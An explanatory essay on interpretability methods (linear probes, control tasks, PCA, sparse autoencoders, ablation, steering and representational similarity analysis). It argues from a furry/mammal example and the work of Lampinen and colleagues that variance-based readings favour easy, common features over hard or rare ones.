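# Whether Learned Feature Representations in AI Models Reveal the Concepts the Model Uses

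## What it means to read a concept inside a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the model's outputs. Much of this work involves finding patterns in the model's internal activity and labelling them, for example as "French text", "truth" or "harmful intent". Researchers have begun to use these labels as evidence about safety. If the pattern labelled "harmful intent" stays weak while a model works, that is reassuring only if the label names the concept the model applies. A label can also seem to fit because the feature is common or simple, because the method favours patterns of that kind, or because of the examples the researcher happened to choose.

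A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Text or an image goes in as numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set by training, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an *activation*. In a large language model, an activation usually has thousands of entries, so we can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. People design the training procedure but don't decide what any entry will stand for.

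A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog". A *representation* is the pattern in the activations that varies with a feature, often a direction in which the activations shift when the feature is present. A *concept* is the rule by which a model sorts cases, including rare and new ones. The field uses these terms more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network and "concept" for any reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. An evaluator here is anyone who judges from a model's representations what it has learned or whether it is safe. The stricter sense of "concept" is the useful one for evaluators, because two different rules can agree on nearly every input a model has met.

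The statement that a model "has the concept *mammal*" can be a weak claim or a strong one. It may mean only that the feature is *decodable*, meaning that an outside reader can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model does anything with it. It may mean that the feature is *causally used*, so that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Or it may mean that "mammal" is the rule the model applies, to whales as much as to dogs. Decodability is easier to show than use, and even a clean demonstration of use does not establish which rule the model applies.

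### Furry and mammal

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 animals: 500 furry mammals, 470 animals that are neither furry nor mammals, and 30 mammals without fur, such as whales. A model predicts whether each animal nurses its young by computing only whether the animal is furry. A researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict "mammal" from the model's activations. The classifier can do no better than label every furry animal a mammal and every other animal a non-mammal, which is correct for 970 of the 1,000 animals. The model never computes "mammal", but many people would take the 97% accuracy as proof that it represents mammals.

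Testing whether the model uses the direction would not reveal the mistake. Pushing a lizard's activation in the direction the classifier found changes the model's output to "nurses its young", and erasing that direction leaves the model unable to distinguish dogs from lizards. We would expect the same results if the direction stood for "mammal".

| Test | Model that computes "furry" | Model that computes "mammal" |
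|---|---|---|
| Classifier for "mammal", all 1,000 animals | 97% correct | 100% correct |
| Same classifier, the 970 animals where the rules agree | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Same classifier, the 30 mammals without fur | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| Pushing a lizard's activation along the direction | output becomes "nurses" | output becomes "nurses" |

The 97% is a *frequency-weighted* average, meaning that each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so the score is 0.97 times a perfect score plus 0.03 times zero. "Frequency-weighted" is not the name of a standard measure. It describes a summary like this one, or a representation in which common features are more prominent than rare ones. With this weighting, the score rises as the test becomes less informative. If 3 of the thousand mammals were furless instead of 30, the same model with the same wrong rule would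 score 99.7%. On a test set of 30 furless mammals and 30 dogs, it would score 50%.

None of these figures is the single correct one. A frequency-weighted score is a fair guide to ordinary animals, and it is enough for someone who will only ever meet dogs and lizards. But an evaluator worried about a situation that is rare or absent from the test data learns almost nothing from that score.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category. A classifier that seems to read "noun" or "verb" from a language model may therefore be identifying the individual word, which is often enough to predict its category.

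### Linear probes and control tasks

The classifier in the example is a *linear probe*. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs them through the model and saves the activation *h* at a chosen layer. The probe computes a score, *w·h + b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is an offset. Training adjusts both until the score is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs that were not used in training. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a probe that tests whether the first layer of a translation model carries the language of the input. The probe starts by guessing randomly between English and French, and if its error settles at a low value, the layer carries that information. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since the probe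 may simply be too simple for the format in which the information is stored.

The probe is kept simple because a powerful one can learn the task itself. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In a real network, the activations would probably retain traces of each species, so such a probe could learn the whale species one by one and score 100% while the model still computed "furry".

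Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe is memorising. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags carry no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on real tags, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5.

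Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to access in the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, by giving each word a fixed random tag, remove the ambiguity of real language and leave a fairly trivial task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control-task accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Both are reasons to treat selectivity as a rough measure. The animal example has a more basic problem. A probe that reads "furry"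 would score 97% on "mammal" and close to chance on random labels for each species, so it would be highly selective and still wrong about the concept. Control tasks guard against a probe that learns too much by itself, but not against one that reads a feature correlated with the labeled one.

Changing the inputs helps test whether a probe reads a concept or something that usually accompanies it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on more data of the kind it was trained on. The feature is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate after someone changes the part of the input that the feature depends on. The researchers studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and probed it for progress through the task. Their first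 probe had an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and left the scene alone. The probe's output hardly changed, although the robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task. The output probably depended on the image and not the instruction. A second probe, trained at a later layer with swapped instructions among its examples, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. The usual score, which weights cases by how often they occur, therefore ranks the second probe much lower, even though it better tracks progress on the instruction.

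### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. Two other tools start from the activations alone.

*Principal component analysis* takes a large set of activations, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Researchers usually inspect the first few directions to see which inputs lie at each end. The directions are ranked by variance, which depends partly on how often a feature occurs. If a yes-or-no feature occurs in a share *p* of the inputs and shifts the activation by a distance *d*, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the total variance. "Furry", which occurs in half the inputs, contributes 0.25*d*². A feature marking only the 30 furless mammals, with the same shift, contributes about 0.03*d*², so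 it would rank far lower however much the model relied on it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that many common analyses treat variance as a measure of importance, and that features with similar roles in a model's computation can carry very different amounts of it.

Probe accuracy does not measure a feature's share of the representation either. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues could decode the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they draw no conclusion from this about which feature shapes the activations more. They instead predict the activations from a list of known features, drop one feature at a time, and record how much worse the prediction gets. This helps with correlated features, since "mammal" would count only for what "furry" leaves unexplained. The method is still observational, so it does not test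 whether the network uses a feature.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) address a different difficulty. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, and one popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks pack in more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE is a second network that tries to unpack them. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one for each nonzero entry. Each entry with its direction is an *SAE feature*, a confusing name for a part of the measuring instrument, and the full set for a layer is a *dictionary*. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average over a large body of data of

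‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. The squared reconstruction error pushes the SAE to lose as little as possible. The sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, pushes it to use few of them, and *λ* sets the exchange rate. Counting the active entries would express the aim more directly, but a count gives training no slope to follow. Researchers also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry and lengthen the directions to match, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser.

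A person or another AI system labels a unit afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. If a unit is most active on dogs, bears and rabbits, "mammal" and "furry" are equally good labels.

Training also favors common features, because the loss is an average over inputs. When the number of units is limited, a unit that serves half the inputs reduces the total error more than one that serves three in a thousand. In *feature absorption*, by contrast, a general unit fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its direction. A "mammal" unit might stay at zero for whales because a "whale" unit covers them, and an evaluator would then mistake a gap in the dictionary for a gap in the model.

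### Ablation and steering

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it and watch the output. *Ablation* removes the activation's component along the direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*u·h*)*u*, where *u* is the direction scaled to length 1. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction by replacing *h* with *h* + *αu*, where *α* sets the strength. When the direction comes from a probe, researchers can calculate how much of it to add. To raise the probe's reading by Δ, Bhardwaj and colleagues add Δ*w*/‖*w*‖², then check whether the model acts as it would on an input where the feature really had the new value.

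Some signals pass the decoding test but fail this one, including the robot's progress signal and a signal about gains and losses in *Representation Without Control* (2026). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even when the models could not use those properties for their task.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that after researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect depends on the rest of the system as well as the target. They cite a parallel in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing a song area disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that area recover. Lampinen and colleagues add that strongly intervening on one representation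 can overwhelm others that also drive the behaviour. Researchers also generally use probes, principal components or clustering to choose what to ablate or steer, and an intervention chosen this way won't target a rare feature that those tools missed.

### What counts as a representation

Philosophers discussed a version of the furry/mammal problem long before researchers probed networks. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in bad light. The state might mean "dog", in which case its response to the horse is an error, or it might mean "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case the response is correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026) use it in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to argue that correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state of an AI model represents. Similarly, the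 whale's activation is an error if the direction means "mammal" but accurate if it means "furry". One influential family of answers appeals to the state's function, including what later parts of the system do with it.

In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) likewise distinguishes patterns that researchers pick out because they vary with something of interest from states that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Lampinen and colleagues take from Cao's philosophical work a working criterion that combines the two. Under this criterion, activity counts as a representation insofar as one can reliably decode the expected content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. In a passage that Yetman quotes, Cao asks that behaviour change "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Whether activity meets the criterion therefore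 depends on how many of those ways the experimenter tests. A feature could pass as "mammal" if steering were tested only on lizards, but fail once whales were checked too.

Yetman's own account gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition is easy to meet. In the example, there is almost exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a mammal, and knowing whether it is furry removes 0.83 bits. The dispute is over robustness. Yetman accepts that robustness depends on the environment, so a model that identifies mammals by their fur might qualify on a farm and fail at an aquarium. He also defends the use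 of correlates, since cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses them as information about objects. This is a fair point about explaining everyday success, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to vouch for behaviour outside the everyday range.

Hu and colleagues turn these distinctions into a research procedure. They separate *represented* information, which an outsider could decode, from *computationally implicated* information, which later computation uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Hu and colleagues also separate showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, they want researchers to state the operation it is supposed to perform and derive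 predictions that rival accounts would not share. The "mammal" account predicts that the model will output "nurses its young" for a whale and the "furry" account predicts that it will not, so one whale tests them better than another 900 dogs would.

Any published reading of a concept raises three questions. What did the researchers read, with which tool, and on what data? Did the model use what they read, and did anyone intervene to find out? What would an evaluator have concluded from the reading about cases that were rare in the data? In the animal example, the reading was a direction that matches "mammal" 97% of the time, the model used it, and the evaluator would have expected the model to answer correctly about whales.

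## An easy rule and a hard rule learned equally well

The network in the animal example had learned the wrong rule, but readings of a network's activations can also mislead when it has learned every rule correctly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to apply an easy rule and a hard rule to the same inputs. The networks learned both well, but their activations varied mostly with the easy one. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could compare what the networks computed with what the usual interpretability tools would have found.

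### Two features with the same job

Each input is a list of zeros and ones, 32 of them according to the paper's main text and 64 according to its appendix. The easy feature is the value of one entry, *A*. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other entries are 1, and 0 otherwise:

easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

The remaining entries are noise. In the main runs the researchers copied *A* into four entries so that both features depended on the same number of entries, but the results were similar with a single copy. A network can pass *A* straight through to the output, but for the hard feature it has to combine *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. With only three of them it can still only guess, because the fourth determines whether the total is odd or even.

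The network is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It has four hidden layers, the last with 64 units, and two outputs, one for each feature. After training on 4,096 examples, it gave the right answer for both features on every new input. The four entries that determine the hard feature can form only 16 combinations, and each would have appeared about 256 times in training, so this case has no equivalent of the whales. On inputs of this kind, the network has both concepts in the strict sense.

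The researchers examined the last hidden layer. The network computes each answer as a single weighted sum of the layer's 64 numbers, so the two features have the same role at this point, each determining one output and nothing else. Each weighted sum is in effect a linear probe built into the network. An outside probe on the same layer could therefore read both features perfectly, and its accuracy would not distinguish them.

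To find a difference, the researchers predicted the activation from the feature, as Shen and colleagues did for speech, and asked how much of the variation in activations the prediction accounted for. Let *φ*(*I*) be the activation for input *I*, after subtracting the average activation, and let *f*(*I*) be the value of the feature. A linear regression finds the weights *W* that best predict *φ*(*I*) from *f*(*I*). The variance explained by the feature is then

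*R*² = 1 − E‖*φ*(*I*) − *W f*(*I*)‖² / E‖*φ*(*I*)‖²

where E is the average over inputs and the double bars give the length of a list of numbers. A value of 0 means that knowing the feature does not help to predict the activation, and a value of 1 means that it predicts the activation completely. The researchers fitted *W* on one set of inputs and calculated *R*² on another. They also made the features statistically independent, so that the measure could not credit the same variance to both.

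In the 2025 follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. Most individual units respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one.

Before any training, a linear probe could already read the easy feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned to output it almost at once. Yet the variance the easy feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. So some of the easy feature's prominence is a by-product of learning the hard one. In runs with four features, Lampinen and colleagues found that adding hard features increased the variance explained by simpler ones, while adding easy features reduced the variance explained by the others.

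### Rare features and the arithmetic of variance

In those experiments, each feature was present in half of the inputs. To test the effect of prevalence, the researchers trained networks on two easy features and two hard ones, with one of each kind present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. Over 32 runs, the rare features tended to explain less variance than common features of equal difficulty, although the networks again answered perfectly on all four. The researchers attribute this to training, where a more frequent feature in effect receives more updates, so the network learns it earlier.

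Part of this result would appear even if training had treated the features identically. As with the furless mammals, a feature that occurs in a share *p* of the inputs and shifts the activation by a distance *d* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. If the shifts are equal, a feature present in 10% of the inputs contributes 36% as much variance as one present in half (0.09*d*² against 0.25*d*²), and a feature present in 1% contributes about 4% as much. The feature present in 10% would need a shift 1.67 times as long to match the one present in half.

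The paper does not separate this arithmetic from the effect of earlier learning. Its test inputs have the same mix of common and rare features as its training inputs, and it does not correct for *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing each feature's variance by its own *p*(1 − *p*) would have separated the two, as would measuring on a test set in which every feature occurs half the time. Any gap that remained would show that training had given rare features a shorter shift. Without that step, the experiment is good evidence that tools that rank features by variance will underrate rare ones, but much weaker evidence that networks represent rare features more faintly.

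A measure that does not involve variance gives stronger evidence on the second point. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital, in three language models. For each kind, they used one linear map to approximate how the model gets from the subject ("France") to the answer ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit the subject's representation and measured how often the model switched to the intended new answer. In the two OLMo models they tested, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data. The rate averaged above 90% once the typical pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model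 reached that count early or late in training.

Frequency therefore seems to affect the form of a representation as well as its share of the variance. But the scores also rose with the models' accuracy in recalling the facts. These models recalled common facts more accurately than rare ones, whereas the small networks had learned everything equally well.

### Why the easy feature dominates

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap between easy and hard features to the order in which a network learns them and the number of ways it can represent a hard feature. They tested the effect of order by training a network fully on one feature before introducing the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, because the network learns it first anyway, but starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap. The hard feature explained more variance at first, but the easy one overtook it soon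 after its own training began, so order explains only part of the gap.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way, with different intermediate results. Suppose the feature is whether exactly one of two entries, *X* and *Y*, is 1. A network can compute "at least one" and "both", then combine them into "at least one but not both". It can also compute "*X* without *Y*" and "*Y* without *X*", and accept either. Both methods give the same answers, but each discards different information, so no formula can fully convert one set of activations into the other. By contrast, all the simple ways of representing the easy feature are equivalent up to a linear map. For a hard feature, a regression that uses only the final answer will miss any variance that comes from the intermediate results.

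To capture that variance, the researchers gave each of the 16 combinations of *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z* its own yes-or-no variable and predicted the activations from all 16. Any function of the four entries is a weighted sum of these variables, so the regression captures whatever method the network uses, provided that the method doesn't involve other entries. A large gap remained even under this more generous measure when the network had learned both features together. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

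This accounts for the gap, but the measure may now overstate the hard feature's share of the variance. It counts all the variance that comes from the feature's four entries, including any that plays no part in computing the sum. According to the paper's appendix, the 16 combinations explain more variance than the easy feature does even in an untrained network, which has not learned to compute anything. The test therefore cannot show that all the variance it counts belongs to the hard feature. An evaluator also couldn't apply the correction to an unfamiliar network, because it requires knowing in advance which entries matter.

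### Transformers, and networks that favour the harder feature

The researchers also studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These had an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the answers one at a time. The inputs were strings of letters, and the eight features ranged from an exact match with a short sequence to the number of matching letters modulo 2. In the decoder's last layer, simpler features again explained more variance. Features whose answers came earlier in the output also explained more, even though the researchers had randomized the order.

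With English sentences generated from a simple grammar, the number of possible answers also had a large effect. Near the output, the identity of a noun, which could be any of many words, explained far more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

The easy feature did not always win:

| Network and task | Feature that explained most variance |
|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, easy and hard features | Easy |
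| The same with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, at the end of training | Hard, by a little |
| Transformer on strings of brackets, end of decoder | Type of the first bracket, the simplest feature |
| Transformer on strings of brackets, end of encoder | Maximum depth of nesting |
| Plain convolutional network, image of one object | Colour |
| ResNet, image of one object | Shape |
| ResNet, image of three objects | Colour and texture ahead of shape |

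A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers. Colour was the easiest feature for it, since a single pixel gives the answer. It learned colour first and shape last, but shape still came to dominate its representation. With three objects this reversed again, and the researchers tried to find out why. Cutting the labels from ten categories to two reduced shape's lead. Adding two objects that the network only had to ignore was enough to put colour and texture ahead of shape.

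The exception among the perceptrons depends on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network relies less on any one of them. With Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights, moderate dropout made the hard feature slightly dominant, but only at the end of training. The easy feature was still dominant earlier, when the network already got the hard one right on 90–95% of new inputs. Transformers on the letter task kept roughly the usual order with or without dropout.

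The 2025 follow-up says that the biases generally persist across optimisers and dropout, which is a fair summary of most of the runs but omits the reversals. The direction of the imbalance changed with the architecture, the number of labels and the presence of irrelevant objects, so an evaluator can't correct for it by always discounting simple features by a similar amount. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to use their findings to correct existing methods.

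These networks were all small and trained on synthetic data. For a more realistic case, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They scored a feature as complex if linear probes could read it only in the network's later layers. Simple features, such as detectors for grass or sky colours, tended to emerge earlier in training, as in the small networks. Complex features tended to matter less to the network's decisions, though they still contributed. This is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on prominent features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann made their two features equally important by design, but in a network trained on photographs, simple features may be prominent partly because they contribute more to its decisions.

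Language models raise a further difficulty because their representations depend heavily on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual later, or the reverse. This could not happen in the small perceptrons, where each feature had one fixed meaning.

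### What principal components leave out

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it finds the easy feature first. When the researchers plotted the small network's activations along the top two components, they saw two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had little visible effect. They then kept only the top components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

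An evaluator who saw that plot would probably conclude that the network had learned one simple rule. This mistake gets easier to make as a network learns more features. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared along the third component, and each additional easy feature, up to four in total, moved it one component further down. If a realistic model computes hundreds of features, a complex one could appear far below the components a researcher would plot.

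Large variance can also come from something other than a feature of interest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies the few extremely large values that appear in language models' activations. It found that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single component held over 90% of the variance from layer 3 to layer 7. In untrained versions of the model, the top component held 4–5%.

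Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested how much a language model depends on the remainder. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2, an early language model with 768 dimensions per activation, had a perplexity of 47. Salfati cut the activations in blocks 3 to 8 down to their top components:

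| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Some of the damage probably comes from the method, since cutting several blocks in a row gives later blocks inputs unlike those in training. Salfati reports this problem in a related experiment. Salfati's explanation is also weak. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity, finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction, and concludes that importance is spread widely. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be just as concentrated as variance. Still, the measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that low-variance directions are unimportant.

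In benchmarks that Barez and colleagues review, principal components did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both steering models and detecting concepts. But sparse autoencoders are also biased towards high-variance features, because of their squared-error loss.

### Comparing networks by similarity

Researchers also use activations to judge whether two systems work alike. The standard tool is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience and can compare systems that share no units, such as a brain and a network. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and record the activity. For each system, they make a table of the distances between the activity patterns for every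 pair of stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. It is high when stimuli that produce similar activity patterns in one system also do so in the other.

A small calculation shows how strongly this favours the easy feature. Suppose a network's activation moves a certain distance when the easy feature changes, moves at right angles to that when the hard feature changes, and does not otherwise vary. Suppose also that the easy feature contributes ten times as much variance as the hard one, as in the figures above, and that the tables use squared distances. This network scores 10/√101, or 0.995, against a network that represents only the easy feature, and 1/√101, or about 0.10, against one that represents only the hard feature. RSA would therefore rate it as nearly identical to the easy-only network, even though it computes both features perfectly. If both features moved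 the activation equally far, each comparison would give 0.71.

Hermann and Lampinen had found this pattern in trained networks in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which was the starting point for the later experiments. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks that relied on the easy one. Networks that had learned the same hard feature also resembled each other less than networks that had learned the same easy one. In their image experiments, pairs of networks that had learned to classify texture had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for pairs that had learned shape and 0.62 for untrained pairs.

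In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed sums modulo 2 could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Someone using RSA to find a match for a network that does the hard task could therefore choose one that can't do it. Changing the distance measure from Euclidean to cosine did not remove the problem.

The choice of stimuli can also mislead. Dujmović and colleagues simulated two systems that transform their inputs in very different ways. Their distance tables were highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles, but only weakly correlated on a set of dogs and aeroplanes. In the set of birds and bicycles, two different properties happened to vary together, much as fur and being a mammal do.

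*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) partially defends similarity measures. It defines two representations as similar when each preserves what is needed to reconstruct the input, and proves that this guarantees similarity on every task whose answer depends only on the input. This condition is demanding, and an ordinary RSA score does not establish it, because a correlation between distance tables can be high even when neither representation preserves the hard feature.

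### Small pushes flip the hard feature

Variance explained measures correlation, so the researchers also tested whether the network used what they had measured. For each feature, they took the activation the regression predicted with the feature present and subtracted the one it predicted with the feature absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference and observed how the outputs changed.

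Moving far enough along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's easy answer for every test input without changing any of the hard answers. Moving along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers, and changed the easy ones only when the movement was extremely large. The network therefore uses both directions causally, and each is specific to its own feature.

The hard answers flipped after a smaller push, which fits the variance figures. When two features are equally common, variance grows with the square of the shift, so a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moves the activation about 3.2 times as far. The two values of the hard feature are closer together, so a smaller push is enough to get from one to the other. The easy feature therefore ranks first by variance, but the hard feature ranks first by how small a push changes an answer.

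### Is it a bias?

One could object to the word "bias" here, because the easy and hard features require different computations, and it is no fault in a network if its activations reflect that. But the strength of a representation also has effects. A smaller disturbance is enough to corrupt the hard answer, and later learning can favour the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a finished network's activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As the features became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. In the 2020 experiments, networks learning from scratch showed a similar preference. They relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a hard one that matched it 90% of the time.

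In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say they have some sympathy with it. They reply that they are concerned with bias in the conclusions people draw. Whatever one calls the imbalance, methods such as principal components and RSA will direct attention to some of the features the network computes and away from others.

The reply holds, but it means that a reading's usefulness depends on the question. Variance is useful evidence about which feature a new classifier trained on the network's activations is likely to pick up. The same number would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the network can compute the hard sum. Safety evaluations often concern the second kind of question. The researchers still see some value in such readings, because the prominent features in their networks did drive behaviour. They worry about a "streetlight effect",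 in which people study the features that are easiest to detect and mistake them for all the features there are.

Ignoring variance and giving every dimension equal weight would not solve the problem. The small network has two outputs, each a weighted sum of the last layer, so at most two of that layer's 64 dimensions can affect its answers, and a method that weighted all 64 equally would mostly measure noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of behaviour and asking which representations are responsible for each part of it. This works well in the small network, where an evaluator who erased the easy feature's direction would find the hard answers still correct and know to keep looking for what produces them. But the evaluator has to think of testing the hard answers, and nobody has a complete list of behaviours to test for a large model.

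### Computing on encrypted data

A linear probe could read the hard feature in the small networks, but it could not do so in the follow-up's final example, which uses homomorphic encryption. *Homomorphic encryption* is a set of techniques for calculating with encrypted data. Each step takes encrypted numbers and produces new encrypted numbers, which decrypt to what the same step would have produced on the original data. Whoever runs the calculation never sees the inputs, the intermediate results or the answer.

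A toy version of one encryption scheme that Lampinen and colleagues cite can compute a sum modulo 2, the same operation as the hard feature. Its key is a secret odd number, say 101. It encrypts a bit by adding a small even number and a multiple of the key. The bit 1 could become 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714 or 1 + 4 + 12 × 101 = 1,217. The scheme decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. Here the remainders are 7 and 5, which are odd, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

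Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,931. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so the result decrypts to 0, the correct value of 1 + 1 modulo 2. Multiplying encrypted bits also works, and addition and multiplication are enough to build any logical circuit. Without the key, the numbers don't reveal the bits they encode. For example, 714 is even and 1,217 is odd, though both encode 1. Real schemes use far larger numbers and are designed to resist deliberate attack.

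A system built this way would compute the hard feature perfectly, but a linear probe on its internal numbers would detect nothing. This is the extreme case of a probe that is too simple for the format. A system can therefore compute in an orderly way even if its representations look disorderly from outside.

One reason to doubt that trained networks come close to this is the amount of computation it requires. In the toy scheme, the remainders grow with every operation and decryption fails once they exceed the key, so practical schemes have to refresh their numbers, which takes a lot of computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar pressures may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. They also point out that separately trained systems often arrive at similar representations. This could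 mean that learning favours certain formats, but it could also mean that the same easy features dominate in all of these systems.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out one such pressure mathematically. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so that the output for an input *x* is *W*₂*W*₁*x* and the hidden activation is *W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel. This let the researchers arrange the activations for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without affecting the outputs. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they similarly arranged the activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted labels on the training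 set.

They then found that robustness to noise in the weights rules out such arrangements, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Under random disturbances to *W*₁ and *W*₂, the expected error grows with ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², where *X* contains all the training inputs, so the most robust networks solve the task with the smallest activations and output weights. In these networks, the training data alone determine the pattern of similarities between inputs, so RSA can compare the networks meaningfully.

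Common training methods often favour small weights, which may be why real networks tend to have activations that reflect their tasks. Braun and colleagues describe this as a tendency of particular training methods, not a general principle. They warn against assuming, without specific justification, that networks with similar functions have similar representations.

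## Rare concepts in the feature dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet

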